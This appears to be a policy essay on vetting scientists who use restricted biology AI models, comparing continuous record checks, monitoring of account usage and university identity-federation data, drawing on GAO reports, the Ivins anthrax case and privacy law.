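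The data that agencies do collect are often unreliable. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO checked 305 statistics that ODNI held on seven agencies in the spring of 2024 and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. The statistics covered eight kinds of data, including continuous vetting, and in seven of the eight most were unreliable. ODNI officials told GAO that they used only the timeliness data to judge progress towards their goals.

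### What agencies and contractors reported

GAO has also surveyed those who use the system. All 45 federal agencies it surveyed replied. Together they employ about 80% of federal personnel, but their answers apply only to those agencies. GAO also surveyed 626 contractors, of whom 48% responded. It chose them so that it could estimate results for contractors in general, with a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points.

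At least 31 agencies reported that continuous vetting, Rap Back or ODNI's record checks had reduced risk, saved money or brought other benefits. They valued up-to-date information most. Several also found it easier to accept staff from another agency, because the government was already checking them. Within the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), DCSA takes about two days to approve the transfer of a vetted employee. Easier transfers could be useful for researchers too.

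GAO also asked both groups how the reform had affected their ability to manage risk while taking on new people.

| Effect on managing risk | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

Agencies were far more positive than contractors, perhaps because they see the alerts first. An estimated 35% of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert. But the survey question concerned hiring, whereas continuous vetting is mainly meant to detect problems among people who already have access. Officials who receive more alerts may also feel better informed without knowing whether they have missed anyone. The survey is good evidence that agencies find the checks useful, but it can't show how many dangerous people the checks stopped.

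### Late software and a growing queue

The Defense Department began work in 2016 on a new IT system for vetting, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), and expected to finish it in 2019. It now aims to finish developing it by the end of fiscal year 2027. The department spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems up to 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz testified that the new cost estimate was reliable but the schedule still was not. Since April 2025, officials had postponed at least 46% of the milestones that depend on NBIS.

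Overbaugh (2026), DCSA's acting director, told the same hearing in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* that his predecessors' account of progress had been "too rosy" and that the agency had been through an identity crisis. Agencies have been running continuous vetting on older systems, and a third of those GAO surveyed said delays to NBIS had disrupted this vetting. The Council rated its progress on managing risk as "Fair" at the end of 2025 and "Poor" by June 2026.

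Alerts also create work that software can't do. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting DCSA investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Partly as a result, DCSA's total queue grew from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Five of the seven agencies that GAO interviewed in 2017 had predicted that continuous evaluation would raise their workloads and costs if nothing else changed. The government has freed some staff by retiring the old reinvestigations, but investigators must now handle problems as they arise instead of on a schedule.

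### Why extend it to researchers

Suppose police charge Ana with threatening to poison her neighbours soon after she renews her status. The issuer might not learn of the charge until her next renewal, and then only if it asks the right question. With continuous vetting, the issuer could suspend her access to the least restricted biological models within days. The provider would not have to wait for her to misuse them, which matters if a single misuse could do great harm.

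Once somebody has built a system for record checks, adding another person also costs almost nothing. The $2.2 billion planned for NBIS between 2025 and 2031 comes to about $80 a year for each of the four million people whom DCSA's services support. That figure covers the IT for all vetting, not just continuous vetting, but leaves out most of the cost of investigators. Adding 10,000 researchers to those four million would make little difference to the total. A private issuer that had to build its own system for 10,000 people would have to spread the cost over them alone.

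It would also have to follow up the alerts. At the federal rate, 10,000 researchers would generate about 450 new alerts a year, or nearly nine a week. Scientists may well get into less trouble than the federal workforce as a whole, or into different kinds of trouble. Most of the alerts would probably have nothing to do with biology.

Whether this would beat more frequent renewals depends on the share of unfit people whom the records reveal. In the earlier example, 1% of 10,000 researchers became unfit each year, and thorough renewal every three years left 150 of them wrongly approved at any moment. Suppose the issuer adds record checks that reveal a share *s* of these people after an average of one month. The number wrongly approved falls to about

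150(1 − *s*) + 8*s*.

If the records reveal half of the unfit researchers, 79 remain, and if they reveal a tenth, 136 remain. Thorough yearly renewal without record checks leaves 50, so record checks would have to reveal about 70% of unfit researchers to do as well. Nobody has published a value of *s* for clearance holders, let alone for biologists.

Continuous vetting is likely to catch few of the relevant changes among researchers, because the most common ones don't appear in criminal or financial records. Police records don't show that a researcher's grant has ended, and a credit file is a poor guide to whether she still works at the university. The US government separates *eligibility*, a judgement about the person, from *access*, which depends on their current job. A clearance holder who leaves a post can lose access and remain eligible, and the Defense Department's count of eligible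 people includes some who have already left. Continuous vetting mostly helps keep the judgement about eligibility up to date.

The case for continuous vetting is therefore strongest for a small group of researchers with access to the most dangerous capabilities. Continuous vetting would supplement both their renewals and the reports from their employers, but could not replace either.

### What a private issuer lacks

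A private issuer would first need legal access to the records. US law lets federal agencies search criminal-history files for security vetting, but an AI company or professional body can't enrol people in Rap Back just because they agree to it. With Ana's written permission, the issuer could buy a credit report and searches of public court records. These records are less complete than the FBI's files, and the issuer would have no access to government intelligence on terrorism. The US government could run the checks for the issuer, much as the FBI does for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and return only a decision.

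That would still leave out scientists outside the US, because a search of American records is unlikely to reveal an arrest in Brazil or a bankruptcy in Japan. An issuer could check Americans strictly and their collaborators abroad hardly at all, or it could try to obtain records under the laws of dozens of countries.

An issuer also doesn't employ the researcher. A federal employee who ignores a security officer's question may lose their job. The agency can move them to other work while it investigates, and it can ask their manager what has been happening. If Ana ignores an AI company's questions, the company can end her access but can't compel her or her university to explain an alert. The university would be better placed to ask about an arrest, but it might be reluctant to monitor its staff for a supplier.

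Someone then has to judge the answers. More than 100 federal departments and agencies take part in the clearance process, and about two dozen besides DCSA conduct investigations. Even so, in the summer of 2025, adjudicators took an average of 37 days to decide moderate-risk cases and 40 days to decide high-risk ones, against goals of 10 and 15. Those were first-time cases, but alerts call for the same kind of judgement. A small professional body would have to train its own adjudicators or hire a contractor, and an AI company might have to judge personal matters, such as whether a biologist's divorce explains her debts.

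Finally, issuers have no common standard for who is fit to use a biological model. The federal guidelines treat heavy debt as a warning partly because a foreign intelligence service might offer to pay it off in return for secrets. It is much less clear that debt makes a virologist more likely to build a weapon. The categories of people whom US law bars from handling dangerous pathogens would be a better starting point, although Congress wrote them for physical samples in American laboratories. Until issuers agree on a standard, one could revoke Ana's access over her debts while another let a colleague convicted of assault keep theirs.

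## The case for watching use of the tool and not the researcher's life

Opponents of continuous vetting think a provider should judge Ana by what she does with its model. They argue that her debts, arrests and medical history are weak evidence of how she uses it, whereas the provider already has a record of every request she makes. They would monitor her account and re-vet her only after a specific event.

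### Monitoring the account

When Ana applies for access, she states a purpose, such as designing viral shells that carry genes into liver cells. Software compares her requests with that purpose. If she starts asking how respiratory viruses spread between ferrets, the software refers the conversation to a member of staff, who reads it and asks her about it if it still looks odd. She may have a new grant. The provider contacts her university or suspends her access only if her answer doesn't settle the matter.

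Feldman and colleagues include a monitoring tier in *Know Your Scientist*. They think filters that judge only the content of a request suit biology poorly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new sequence will do.

To keep rechecks from becoming arbitrary, the provider should publish the events that trigger one. A list might look like this.

| Event | What the provider rechecks |
|---|---|
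| Requests move outside the declared purpose | The purpose, first with Ana and then with the head of her project |
| Logins from a new country, or a sudden jump in use | Whether Ana is the person using the account |
| Repeated attempts to get round a safeguard | The conversations, then the purpose |
| A report from her employer or a colleague | The facts in the report |
| A request for a more dangerous tool | Everything, as in a first application |

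Anthropic already does something similar with ordinary accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) reports that from July the company could ask for government ID and a selfie from a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations but not banned. This confirms who someone is, but not where they work or what they intend.

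Misusing a model requires using it, so the provider's usage log will contain some trace of the misuse, even if nobody recognises it. Police and credit files may contain no warning sign, because a scientist who misuses a model may never have been arrested or missed a loan payment.

### Investigating 1,500 people to find one

Suppose that 100,000 researchers have vetted access, two of them are threats, and record checks flag 1.5% of the researchers each year, including one of the two. Staff would investigate 1,500 people to find one threat, and the other 1,499 would have to explain a debt or an arrest that had nothing to do with biology. The second threat would be among the 98,500 people the checks passed.

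More generally, if *N* researchers include *K* threats, and the checks flag a share *f* of researchers and catch a share *s* of threats, the number of investigations for each threat found is *fN*/(*sK*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | People investigated each year | Threats found | Investigations per threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
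| There are 20 threats, not 2 | 1,500 | 10 | 150 |
| The checks catch a tenth of threats | 1,500 | 0.2 | 7,500 |
| The checks flag 4.5%, the federal rate of new alerts | 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| The checks flag 0.43%, the rate at which US select agent checks restrict people | 430 | 1 | 430 |
| The checks work no better than picking names at random | 1,500 | 0.03 | 50,000 |

Two of these rows use published rates. The federal rate somewhat overstates the number of people, because one person can generate several alerts. The 0.43% comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people as barred from access. The most common reason, unlawful immigration status, applied to seven of them and is poor evidence that someone wants to build a weapon. A check this narrow would flag fewer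 innocent people but probably miss more threats, so 430 is optimistic.

Even a better test would flag mostly innocent people. The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a 2009 report on laboratory security, repeats an example about lie detectors. A fairly accurate test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, would flag about 1,606 people, including eight of the spies. If examiners set the test to accuse only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies would pass. One employee in a thousand is a spy in that example, fifty times the share of threats assumed above. At the more sensitive setting, the test would flag some 16,000 of the 100,000 researchers and catch 1.6 threats on average, or one for every 10,000 people flagged.

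Records can also be wrong. By 2009 the select agent programme had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, according to the National Academies. Applicants appealed 58 of those rejections and won 22 of the appeals. Appeals at the time could only correct factual errors, so at least 11% of the rejections seem to have been based on a mistake.

Usage monitoring also produces false alarms, but they may be quicker to resolve. Suppose each of the 100,000 researchers sends 2,000 requests a year, and the software wrongly flags one request in 10,000. That makes 20,000 false alarms a year, which two full-time staff could review at ten minutes each. If investigating a person takes ten hours, 1,500 investigations would need about nine full-time staff. These figures are illustrative, and vetted virologists might well set off far more alarms, because their legitimate work resembles the misuse the software is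 meant to detect.

### Bruce Ivins

The closest real case is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that Ivins was responsible. He denied it, and he died of an apparently intentional overdose in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the case. A scientific panel found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

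A federal judge had a panel, mostly psychiatrists, review Ivins's mental-health records. The panel concluded that decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens (quoted in Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). According to Good Morning America, the panel also found that officials could have discovered the evidence in his medical record if they had pursued it.

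Officials had several chances to look into Ivins's mental health. On clearance forms, he put question marks beside the items about depression and multiple personality disorders, and nobody followed up. His therapists sent letters, but officials never read them because they were long and hard to decipher. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a talk in which Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist who sat on the panel, gave these details. The Army granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, according to CBS News.

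The warning signs about Ivins were in his therapists' files, which a search of criminal and credit records would not have reached. Supporters of continuous vetting can fairly say that nobody was looking for those signs, but to catch someone like him, an issuer would have to read scientists' medical records. That could itself be dangerous, because some scientists would avoid treatment. The panel found that only Ivins's involuntary commitment to psychiatric care prevented him from carrying out a mass shooting in 2008.

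Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed a bioterrorist profile exists. The National Academies cite a review of terrorism research that found mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

Fort Detrick also had something like a usage log. Electronic door records showed Ivins alone in the laboratory late on many evenings before the letters went out, a pattern the FBI later emphasized. Nobody questioned those hours at the time. When investigators did, he said he had gone there to get away from problems at home. A reviewer with the door records could have asked about his hours years before the FBI did, but the records couldn't show why he was there.

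Ivins finally lost his access after a series of specific events. The Army withdrew his access to the strain used in the attacks in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. It barred him from all its laboratories in March 2008 because he had not immediately reported an accident. Some of Fort Detrick's earlier failures were more basic. PBS reports that two unpublished security reviews found dozens of former employees on its personnel lists, and new staff working with deadly germs before anyone had finished their background checks.

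### What advisers recommended, and what laboratories now do

After the FBI named Ivins, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to make sure people with access to select agents were reliable. The board looked at programmes for nuclear and chemical weapons staff, which can include psychological tests, lie detectors, credit checks and continual monitoring. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), advised against requiring such a programme for biologists nationwide.

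The board found little evidence that the extra checks could identify people who posed a threat. It wrote that credit checks were "essentially meaningless" as a measure of whether someone could be bribed or coerced, because graduate students and senior professors have such different finances. It was also unconvinced that psychological tests could reveal malicious intent. It feared that strict vetting would push talented young scientists into other fields and isolate those who stayed, which might increase the danger.

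But NSABB did support some record checks. The FBI already received automatic notice if an approved person was arrested and fingerprinted, and it had recently begun comparing approved people's names with terrorism and other databases about every six months. The board wanted the government to make these comparisons permanent. In effect, it accepted continuous vetting for a short list of serious matters and rejected it for personal finances and character.

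The board's conclusions have weaknesses. The fear that scientists would leave was only a prediction. The board also acknowledged that investigators had not briefed it on how the vetting of Ivins had gone wrong, and the psychiatrists' findings came out two years later. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp objects that expert panels dismissed intrusive monitoring even though an insider had carried out the most notorious attack, and argues that microbiologists should accept the same scrutiny as nuclear weapons scientists.

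Nuclear vetting also fails, however. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes a study of a US submarine base where roughly 1,000 service members had passed a nuclear reliability programme. In a single year, four of them committed suicide or murder, and one did both. The programme had not identified any of the four as dangerous.

The National Academies and NSABB both put more trust in colleagues. According to research the National Academies reviewed, people who plan an attack rarely act on impulse and often give signs beforehand that trained co-workers could notice. Record checks and usage monitoring can't show that Ana has become withdrawn at work or has started to talk about revenge. Relying on colleagues works only if they speak up, and Schouten names their reluctance to report each other as a major obstacle.

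The US government adopted part of this approach in 2012. Its rules now class the most dangerous select agents, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, as Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and must keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect safety or security, and the laboratory must train them to do so. Each laboratory designs its own procedures.

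Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of how many threats these assessments have found or how many scientists they have driven away. The summary of the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024 gives the number of people approved for access (8,902) but not the number whom laboratories removed after a suitability assessment. It also reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since the programme began in 2003. That record mainly reflects safe handling, and because there are so few attackers to detect, it is almost no evidence of whether the assessments work.

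There is better evidence about the laws of 2001 and 2002, which introduced background checks for people working with select agents. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after those laws. The number of papers and authors grew, but authors left the field faster than those studying a bacterium the laws did not cover, and each million dollars of funding yielded between a half and a fifth as many papers. The study couldn't separate the effect of vetting people from the effects of new security, paperwork and a sudden increase in funding. Still, it supports the complaint that regulation made research less efficient more than the fear that it would drive researchers out of the field.

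### Suspicion that falls unevenly

Some signs that security officials look for are much more common in some groups than in others. Among people caught spying on the United States after 1990, 58% had relatives or close friends abroad, according to figures the National Academies cite. Suppose 30% of the 100,000 researchers have such ties, which may be low for biology. Investigating all of them would put most immigrants under suspicion and take 30,000 investigations to find 1.2 threats on average. A researcher with such ties would be only about twice as likely as the average researcher to be a threat.

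The US Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in November 2018 to combat economic espionage, shows how scrutiny of researchers' lives can go wrong. By December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases with nearly 150 defendants, of whom almost 90% were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the academics faced charges of hiding links to Chinese institutions rather than stealing secrets. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. Anming Hu lost his job at the University of Tennessee before a judge acquitted him.

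The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no evidence that prejudice had driven its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

Scientists who were never charged also felt the effects. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the winter of 2021–22 and published the results in *PNAS* in 2023. Of the respondents, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who thought about leaving did not necessarily go. Violence against Asian Americans during the pandemic had also frightened people.

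A prosecution is also far more serious than a record check, so we can't use the survey to predict how many biologists would refuse continuous vetting. But it suggests that researchers react to how the authorities treat people like them, even when they haven't been investigated themselves. If an AI programme counted foreign ties as a warning sign, some of its best potential users might never apply. Usage monitoring can be unfair as well, for instance if the software flags requests in imperfect English more readily. A provider could test for that by comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

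### Whether the intrusion is lawful

US constitutional law gives the government wide latitude to run background checks. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contract employees at a NASA laboratory in California objected to questions about treatment for drug use and to open-ended forms the government sent to their references. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, but it upheld the checks because the questions were reasonable for an employer to ask and federal law limited what the government could disclose. The Court expressly declined to make the government prove that its questions were necessary or the least intrusive available.

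That decision concerned the government as an employer, and the Constitution doesn't normally bind private companies. If an AI company bought reports on Ana from a background-check firm, it would have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An employer must tell a worker in writing that it will obtain a report, get her written permission, and show her the report before acting on it. An AI company isn't Ana's employer, so it would be safest to get her written instructions. If it then refused her access because of the report, it would have to tell her which firm supplied it and that she could dispute any errors. The Act requires a permitted purpose, accuracy and notice, but it doesn't require the information in a report, such as a credit score, to be relevant to virology.

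The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only personal data that are relevant and necessary for its purpose. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if Ana can't do her job without the tool. The issuer could claim a legitimate interest instead, but would have to weigh it against her rights. Criminal records have stronger protection. A private body may generally process them only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it, so an AI company could not continuously check European scientists' convictions on its own initiative.

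Where a public authority does the checking, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also applies. The checks interfere with private life, so they must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be proportionate to that aim. Preventing a biological attack is plainly a legitimate aim. It would be harder to show that general record checks help to achieve it, since the US advisers who looked for evidence found little.

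European law limits usage monitoring too. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. It held that national courts should have asked whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. A provider could meet that standard more easily than an issuer searching Ana's finances, since it would look only at how she used its own product. But it would have to tell her clearly what it monitors, and it should let staff read only the conversations that an automated system has flagged.

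### What the monitor can't see

For many scientists, a stranger reading their unpublished research is worse than a credit check. Ana's requests might reveal a drug candidate months before her university files a patent. Anthropic has its own drug programme, so a pharmaceutical company could reasonably object to Anthropic's staff reading its chemists' requests. A provider can keep reviewers separate from its own scientists, log which conversations the reviewers open, and delete unopened ones after a short period. It could also pay an outside body to review conversations. Customers would still have to trust that these safeguards worked.

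Each provider also sees only how its own tool is used. Someone could ask one company's model about growing a virus, another's about altering its surface and a third's about keeping it stable in air, and each set of requests might look like ordinary research. The providers could send warnings to a shared issuer, but they will have none to send if no single conversation looks suspicious. Pooling the conversations instead would expose far more confidential work. And if Ana has a full copy of a model on her own computer, the company that made it can't see how she uses it.

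A reviewer also can't always infer intent from text, because a trained scientist who wants to deceive a monitor can invent a plausible project. Record checks have the advantage of using evidence that the researcher didn't write for the provider to read, but this helps only if the evidence has some connection with misuse.

Supporters of record checks also appeal to the size of the possible disaster. If each investigation costs $2,000, finding one threat among 1,500 people costs $3 million. If that person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $1 billion, far more than the $3 million spent on investigations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* also warns against assuming that well-liked staff are trustworthy. It gives the example of Ahmed Wali Karzai, a powerful Afghan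 official, whose trusted head of security murdered him after seven years of working with the family.

However, the cost argument would also justify investigating all 100,000 researchers. On the same figures, that would cost $200 million, or $100 million for each of the two threats, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm. The argument would equally justify investigating researchers chosen at random, so it doesn't show that police and credit records are a good way to choose whom to investigate. It also leaves out the vaccines and treatments that might never exist if scientists gave up the work.

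### Whether outside records predict misuse

The two sides disagree most about whether criminal, financial and similar records can predict which trained scientists will misuse their access. The opening example depends on the assumption that they can. If checks flag 1.5% of researchers but catch half the threats, a flagged researcher is 33 times as likely as the average one to be a threat. Nobody has shown that flagged biologists are that much more likely to be threats.

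Evidence from espionage gives reason to doubt the value of watching researchers' lives. According to the study that the National Academies and Schouten both cite, money was the only motive for 74% of American spies in the 1980s but for only 7% (one person) of those after 1990. Officials who built their checks around the debts of spies in the 1980s would have been looking for the wrong sign in the 1990s. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014), a report on a meeting of scientists, universities and the FBI, acknowledges that criminal checks identify only some of the people who could do harm.

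Schouten notes that people who become a threat after they are hired are probably more common than those who join to do harm. This is a good argument for checking again after the first vetting, but it supports usage monitoring and reports from colleagues just as well.

Biological attacks by scientists are too rare for a direct test, so researchers would have to study related misconduct, such as stealing materials, running forbidden experiments or deliberately evading a tool's safeguards. They could match each confirmed offender with a scientist of similar age, field and access who had done nothing wrong. Reviewers who didn't know which scientists had offended would then check everyone's records from before the misconduct for a fixed set of warning signs. If the signs appeared in the records of 15% of the offenders and 5% of the others, about 140 people in each group would normally be enough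 to detect the difference. The study should leave out cases that were discovered through record checks, because including them would make the warning signs look more predictive than they are.

Even that result would do little to support the 33-fold assumption, because it would mean that offenders were only three times as likely as others to have a warning sign. If the same ratio held for the two threats among 100,000 researchers, checks that flagged 1.5% of the researchers would catch about 4.5% of the threats, and staff would investigate nearly 17,000 people for each threat they found.

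An AI company could run a second test among researchers who consented to it. For three years, one team would collect record alerts without acting on them, except in immediate danger. Another team would review usage without seeing those alerts. At the end, they would compare which method had flagged the people who turned out to have misused the tool and how many innocent people each had flagged. They would also count the scientists who had declined to take part. Serious misuse would probably be so rare that the test could measure false alarms and refusals better than detection.

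The US government could publish useful data much sooner. Since at least 2009, the FBI has run checks between renewals on people approved to work with select agents. It could report how many people it has flagged and why, how many lost access, and whether any had misused a pathogen. If almost all the useful alerts came from violent crime and terrorism databases, an issuer could ask the government to check only those and leave out Ana's bank account.

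## Whether universities know who still works for them

A police record won't show that Ana has changed jobs, and her requests to a model may look the same as before. The obvious place to check is her university's staff list. Short-lived credentials and instant warnings both depend on that list when someone leaves. Universities already share parts of it with outside services through a common login system, whose rules specify how current the information must be.

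### Logging in through a university

Suppose an AI company lets scientists sign in with their university accounts. GÉANT's *Identity Federation*, a guide from the association of Europe's research networks, describes the parts involved. A scientist named Ana picks her university from a list on the company's page. The page sends her browser to the university's own login page, where she enters her password without the company seeing it. The university's *identity provider*, the system that checks staff and student logins, then sends the company a signed statement about her. The company checks the signature and uses the statement to decide whether to let her in.

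For this to work, the company and the university need each other's technical details and signing keys. National bodies called *identity federations* collect these, and *eduGAIN*, a service run by GÉANT, exchanges them between countries. At the end of 2025, eduGAIN connected 83 federations with 6,202 identity providers and 3,906 services (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, 2026, *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*). Federations from Burkina Faso, Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania and Togo joined that year.

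The university's statement can include *affiliation attributes*, which put Ana in broad categories such as "faculty", "staff", "student" or "alum". The most useful attribute here, eduPersonScopedAffiliation, adds the institution, as in "faculty@cam.ac.uk". According to *Guidelines for expressing affiliation information*, from the European research-login project AARC, a person can have several affiliations, and some may be with private companies. None of these categories shows which project Ana is working on.

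GÉANT also offers a simpler check called InAcademia, which confirms that someone is a student, staff member or faculty member. Shops use it to offer academic discounts. An AI company could use something similar, but it would still rely on the university's records.

### When the clock starts

REFEDS (2023), the international group that writes common rules for these federations, lets a university make two claims about how up to date its affiliation data is. Under ePA-1m, the affiliation that outside services see matches the university's records as they stood within the previous 31 calendar days. Under ePA-1d, the limit is one working day. A university that claims ePA-1d must also claim ePA-1m.

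Both claims measure the delay between a change in the university's records and a change in what its login system reports, not the delay between Ana's last day at work and the update to her records. REFEDS acknowledges that personnel offices fall behind at busy times and may backdate entries when they catch up. This doesn't affect the claim, and neither does the grace period during which some universities let staff keep their privileges after they leave.

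Suppose Ben, a postdoctoral researcher on a short contract in Ana's laboratory, leaves on 1 March. The issuer gives him a new one-day credential each morning as long as the university's login system still lists him as staff. The personnel office doesn't record his departure until 10 April, when it enters 1 March as his leaving date. By then Ben has received 40 credentials since he left, and the last may work until 11 April.

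The table shows how long Ben could keep access, assuming that all the relevant dates are working days.

| When the university records the departure | How soon its login system reflects the change | Last credential ends by | Access after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, with effect from 1 March | The same day | 2 March | 1 day |
| 10 April | The same day | 11 April | 41 days |
| 10 April | One working day | 12 April | 42 days |
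| 10 April | 31 days | 12 May | 72 days |

The university keeps its promise to REFEDS in every row. However, Sweden's identity federation, SWAMID, describes the monthly claim as a change within one month of someone's departure. On that reading, Ben's university broke its promise on 1 April. An AI company that relied on the claim would need to specify in its contracts which event starts the one-month period.

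Backdating also hides the delay from anyone who checks later. Once the office has entered 1 March, Ben's file shows that he left that day but not that he still had access for another 41 days. To measure the delay properly, an auditor would take a random sample of leavers and compare each person's last day at work, the day somebody entered the departure, and the day the login system stopped reporting the affiliation. An issuer could ask for these figures before it relies on what a university reports.

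### How many universities make the claims

CILogon, a US service that connects university logins to research computing systems, supports over 5,000 identity providers, but it says there is no list of which ones support the REFEDS framework and no data on its adoption.

Part of the reason is technical. REFEDS could have asked universities that adopt the framework to add a public label to their entries in the federation's records, so that anyone could count them. Its working group polled the community on this and found no consensus. In *REFEDS Assurance Recommendations*, a draft from when the group was planning its work for 2021, Ziegler, Barton and colleagues called adoption "still fairly low". They expected universities to hold back until services asked for the information, much as website owners and browser makers had each waited for the other to act on revocation.

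More recent evidence suggests slow progress. Kremers and colleagues list a minimum assurance requirement for eduGAIN's members as "yet to be implemented". In February 2026 the UK federation was still asking institutions whether the framework might interest them (*Invitation for collaboration on the REFEDS Assurance Framework*, 2026). South Africa's federation, SAFIRE (2025), expects to make the attribute that carries these claims mandatory.

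Some universities do make the claims. Stanford University releases the monthly claim for users with a valid university card number on record. But the value of such a claim depends on the practices that support it. SWAMID has no freshness rule of its own and treats the monthly claim as a result of good identity management.

An AI company would also have trouble finding out in advance which universities qualify. Puhuri's *HPC LUMI usecase* (2023) describes this problem in a login system for the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. Identity providers didn't indicate what they could promise, so the system's operators found it hard to decide early on whether to enforce a minimum standard. A company that refused everyone without a daily claim might shut out most of its customers on the first day. It could start by accepting the monthly claim, announce a date for requiring the daily one, and ask the largest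 universities what they need. The framework got its first major use in this way, when NIH decided to ask for assurance information starting in 2021.

### People the records miss

Ben has a contract and a last payday, but a visiting scientist may never have been on the payroll, so no final payment prompts anyone to remove her. An honorary professor may have no end date at all. The university may correctly list both as members long after they have stopped coming in.

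Graduates often keep their accounts, and REFEDS doesn't require a university to close a leaver's account, only to correct the affiliation. If an AI company checks only that Ben can log in, he may keep passing the check as an alumnus for years after he leaves, so the company has to check his affiliation category every time. The freshness claims cover only faculty, students, staff, employees and members, and the first version of the framework left out staff and employees. Many universities would class someone like Ben as staff, so the company should require version 2.

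A researcher may also have two employers. If Ben joins a biotechnology company but keeps an honorary post at the university, he is still affiliated with it, although it no longer supervises his work. The provider needs to know which employer its decision relied on.

Usernames can also pass from one person to another. REFEDS lets a university disclose that it may reassign a readable username after a gap of at least a year. A provider that knew Ben only by that username could then give his access to a newcomer. REFEDS suggests closing accounts that nobody has logged into for a year. An identifier that the university promises never to reassign is safer, and both of REFEDS's ready-made sets of requirements, Cappuccino and Espresso, include one.

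Those sets are less helpful on freshness. Espresso, the stricter one, requires the university to have verified the person's identity well but requires only monthly freshness. The university may omit even that if it doesn't release an affiliation. A provider could therefore require Espresso without learning whether Ben still works there.

Services that sit between universities and providers can also preserve old information. CILogon keeps the attributes it receives until someone asks it to erase them or the university sends a new value that isn't empty. If Ben's university stops sending an affiliation, the old one could remain on file. GÉANT describes a related case in which a user registers through a university and later logs in with a linked account that has weaker checks. If Ben does this with a personal account, he may never use the university's login system again, so the provider won't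 see the correction on 10 April or later.

### Separate visas for separate facts

Genomics has the most developed answer to these problems. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) writes standards for sharing genetic and health data. Its *Passport* is a bundle of signed digital statements called *visas*, each covering one fact about a researcher. Visas come in five standard types.

| Visa | What it records | What Ben's departure changes |
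|---|---|---|
| AffiliationAndRole | His role at a named institution | It becomes false |
| ResearcherStatus | That somebody recognises him as a genuine researcher | Perhaps nothing |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | That he has accepted certain rules | Nothing |
| ControlledAccessGrants | That a committee has approved his use of a dataset | It depends on whether the approval relied on his post |
| LinkedIdentities | That two or more accounts belong to him | Nothing, unless he loses one of the accounts |

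Every visa states which organisation made the statement, when it did so, and when the visa expires. It can also show who within the organisation vouched for the fact: the researcher, a colleague, a computer system, an official with authority to bind the institution, or a data access committee. A provider can refuse a visa in which the researcher vouches for their own job.

Recording both times lets a provider spot old evidence in a new credential. If Ben asks at time *t* for access lasting *L*, one of GA4GH's two permitted checks is

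*t* + *L* < min(*E*, *A* + *M*),

where *E* is the visa's expiry, *A* is when the organisation made the statement, and *M* is the greatest age the provider will accept. The sample affiliation visa in the standard shows why *A* matters. Its issuer created it on 26 January 2020, to last two weeks, but the underlying statement dates from 9 February 2019. A provider that looked only at the issue date would think the visa was new. One that set *M* at 30 days would reject it.

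One visa can also depend on another. A committee can approve Ben's use of a dataset on condition that he has a valid affiliation visa from a particular university. Once the affiliation visa expires, he can't obtain further access under the approval, even if that has months left. Where a decision needs several visas, the provider must use the earliest expiry among them. Software that can't process a visa's conditions must reject that visa.

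For restricted biology models, an issuer could use the same structure to keep Ben's identity check valid for five years, recheck his post monthly and tie his project approval to a grant. This would also solve the two-employer problem, because the condition names the institution.

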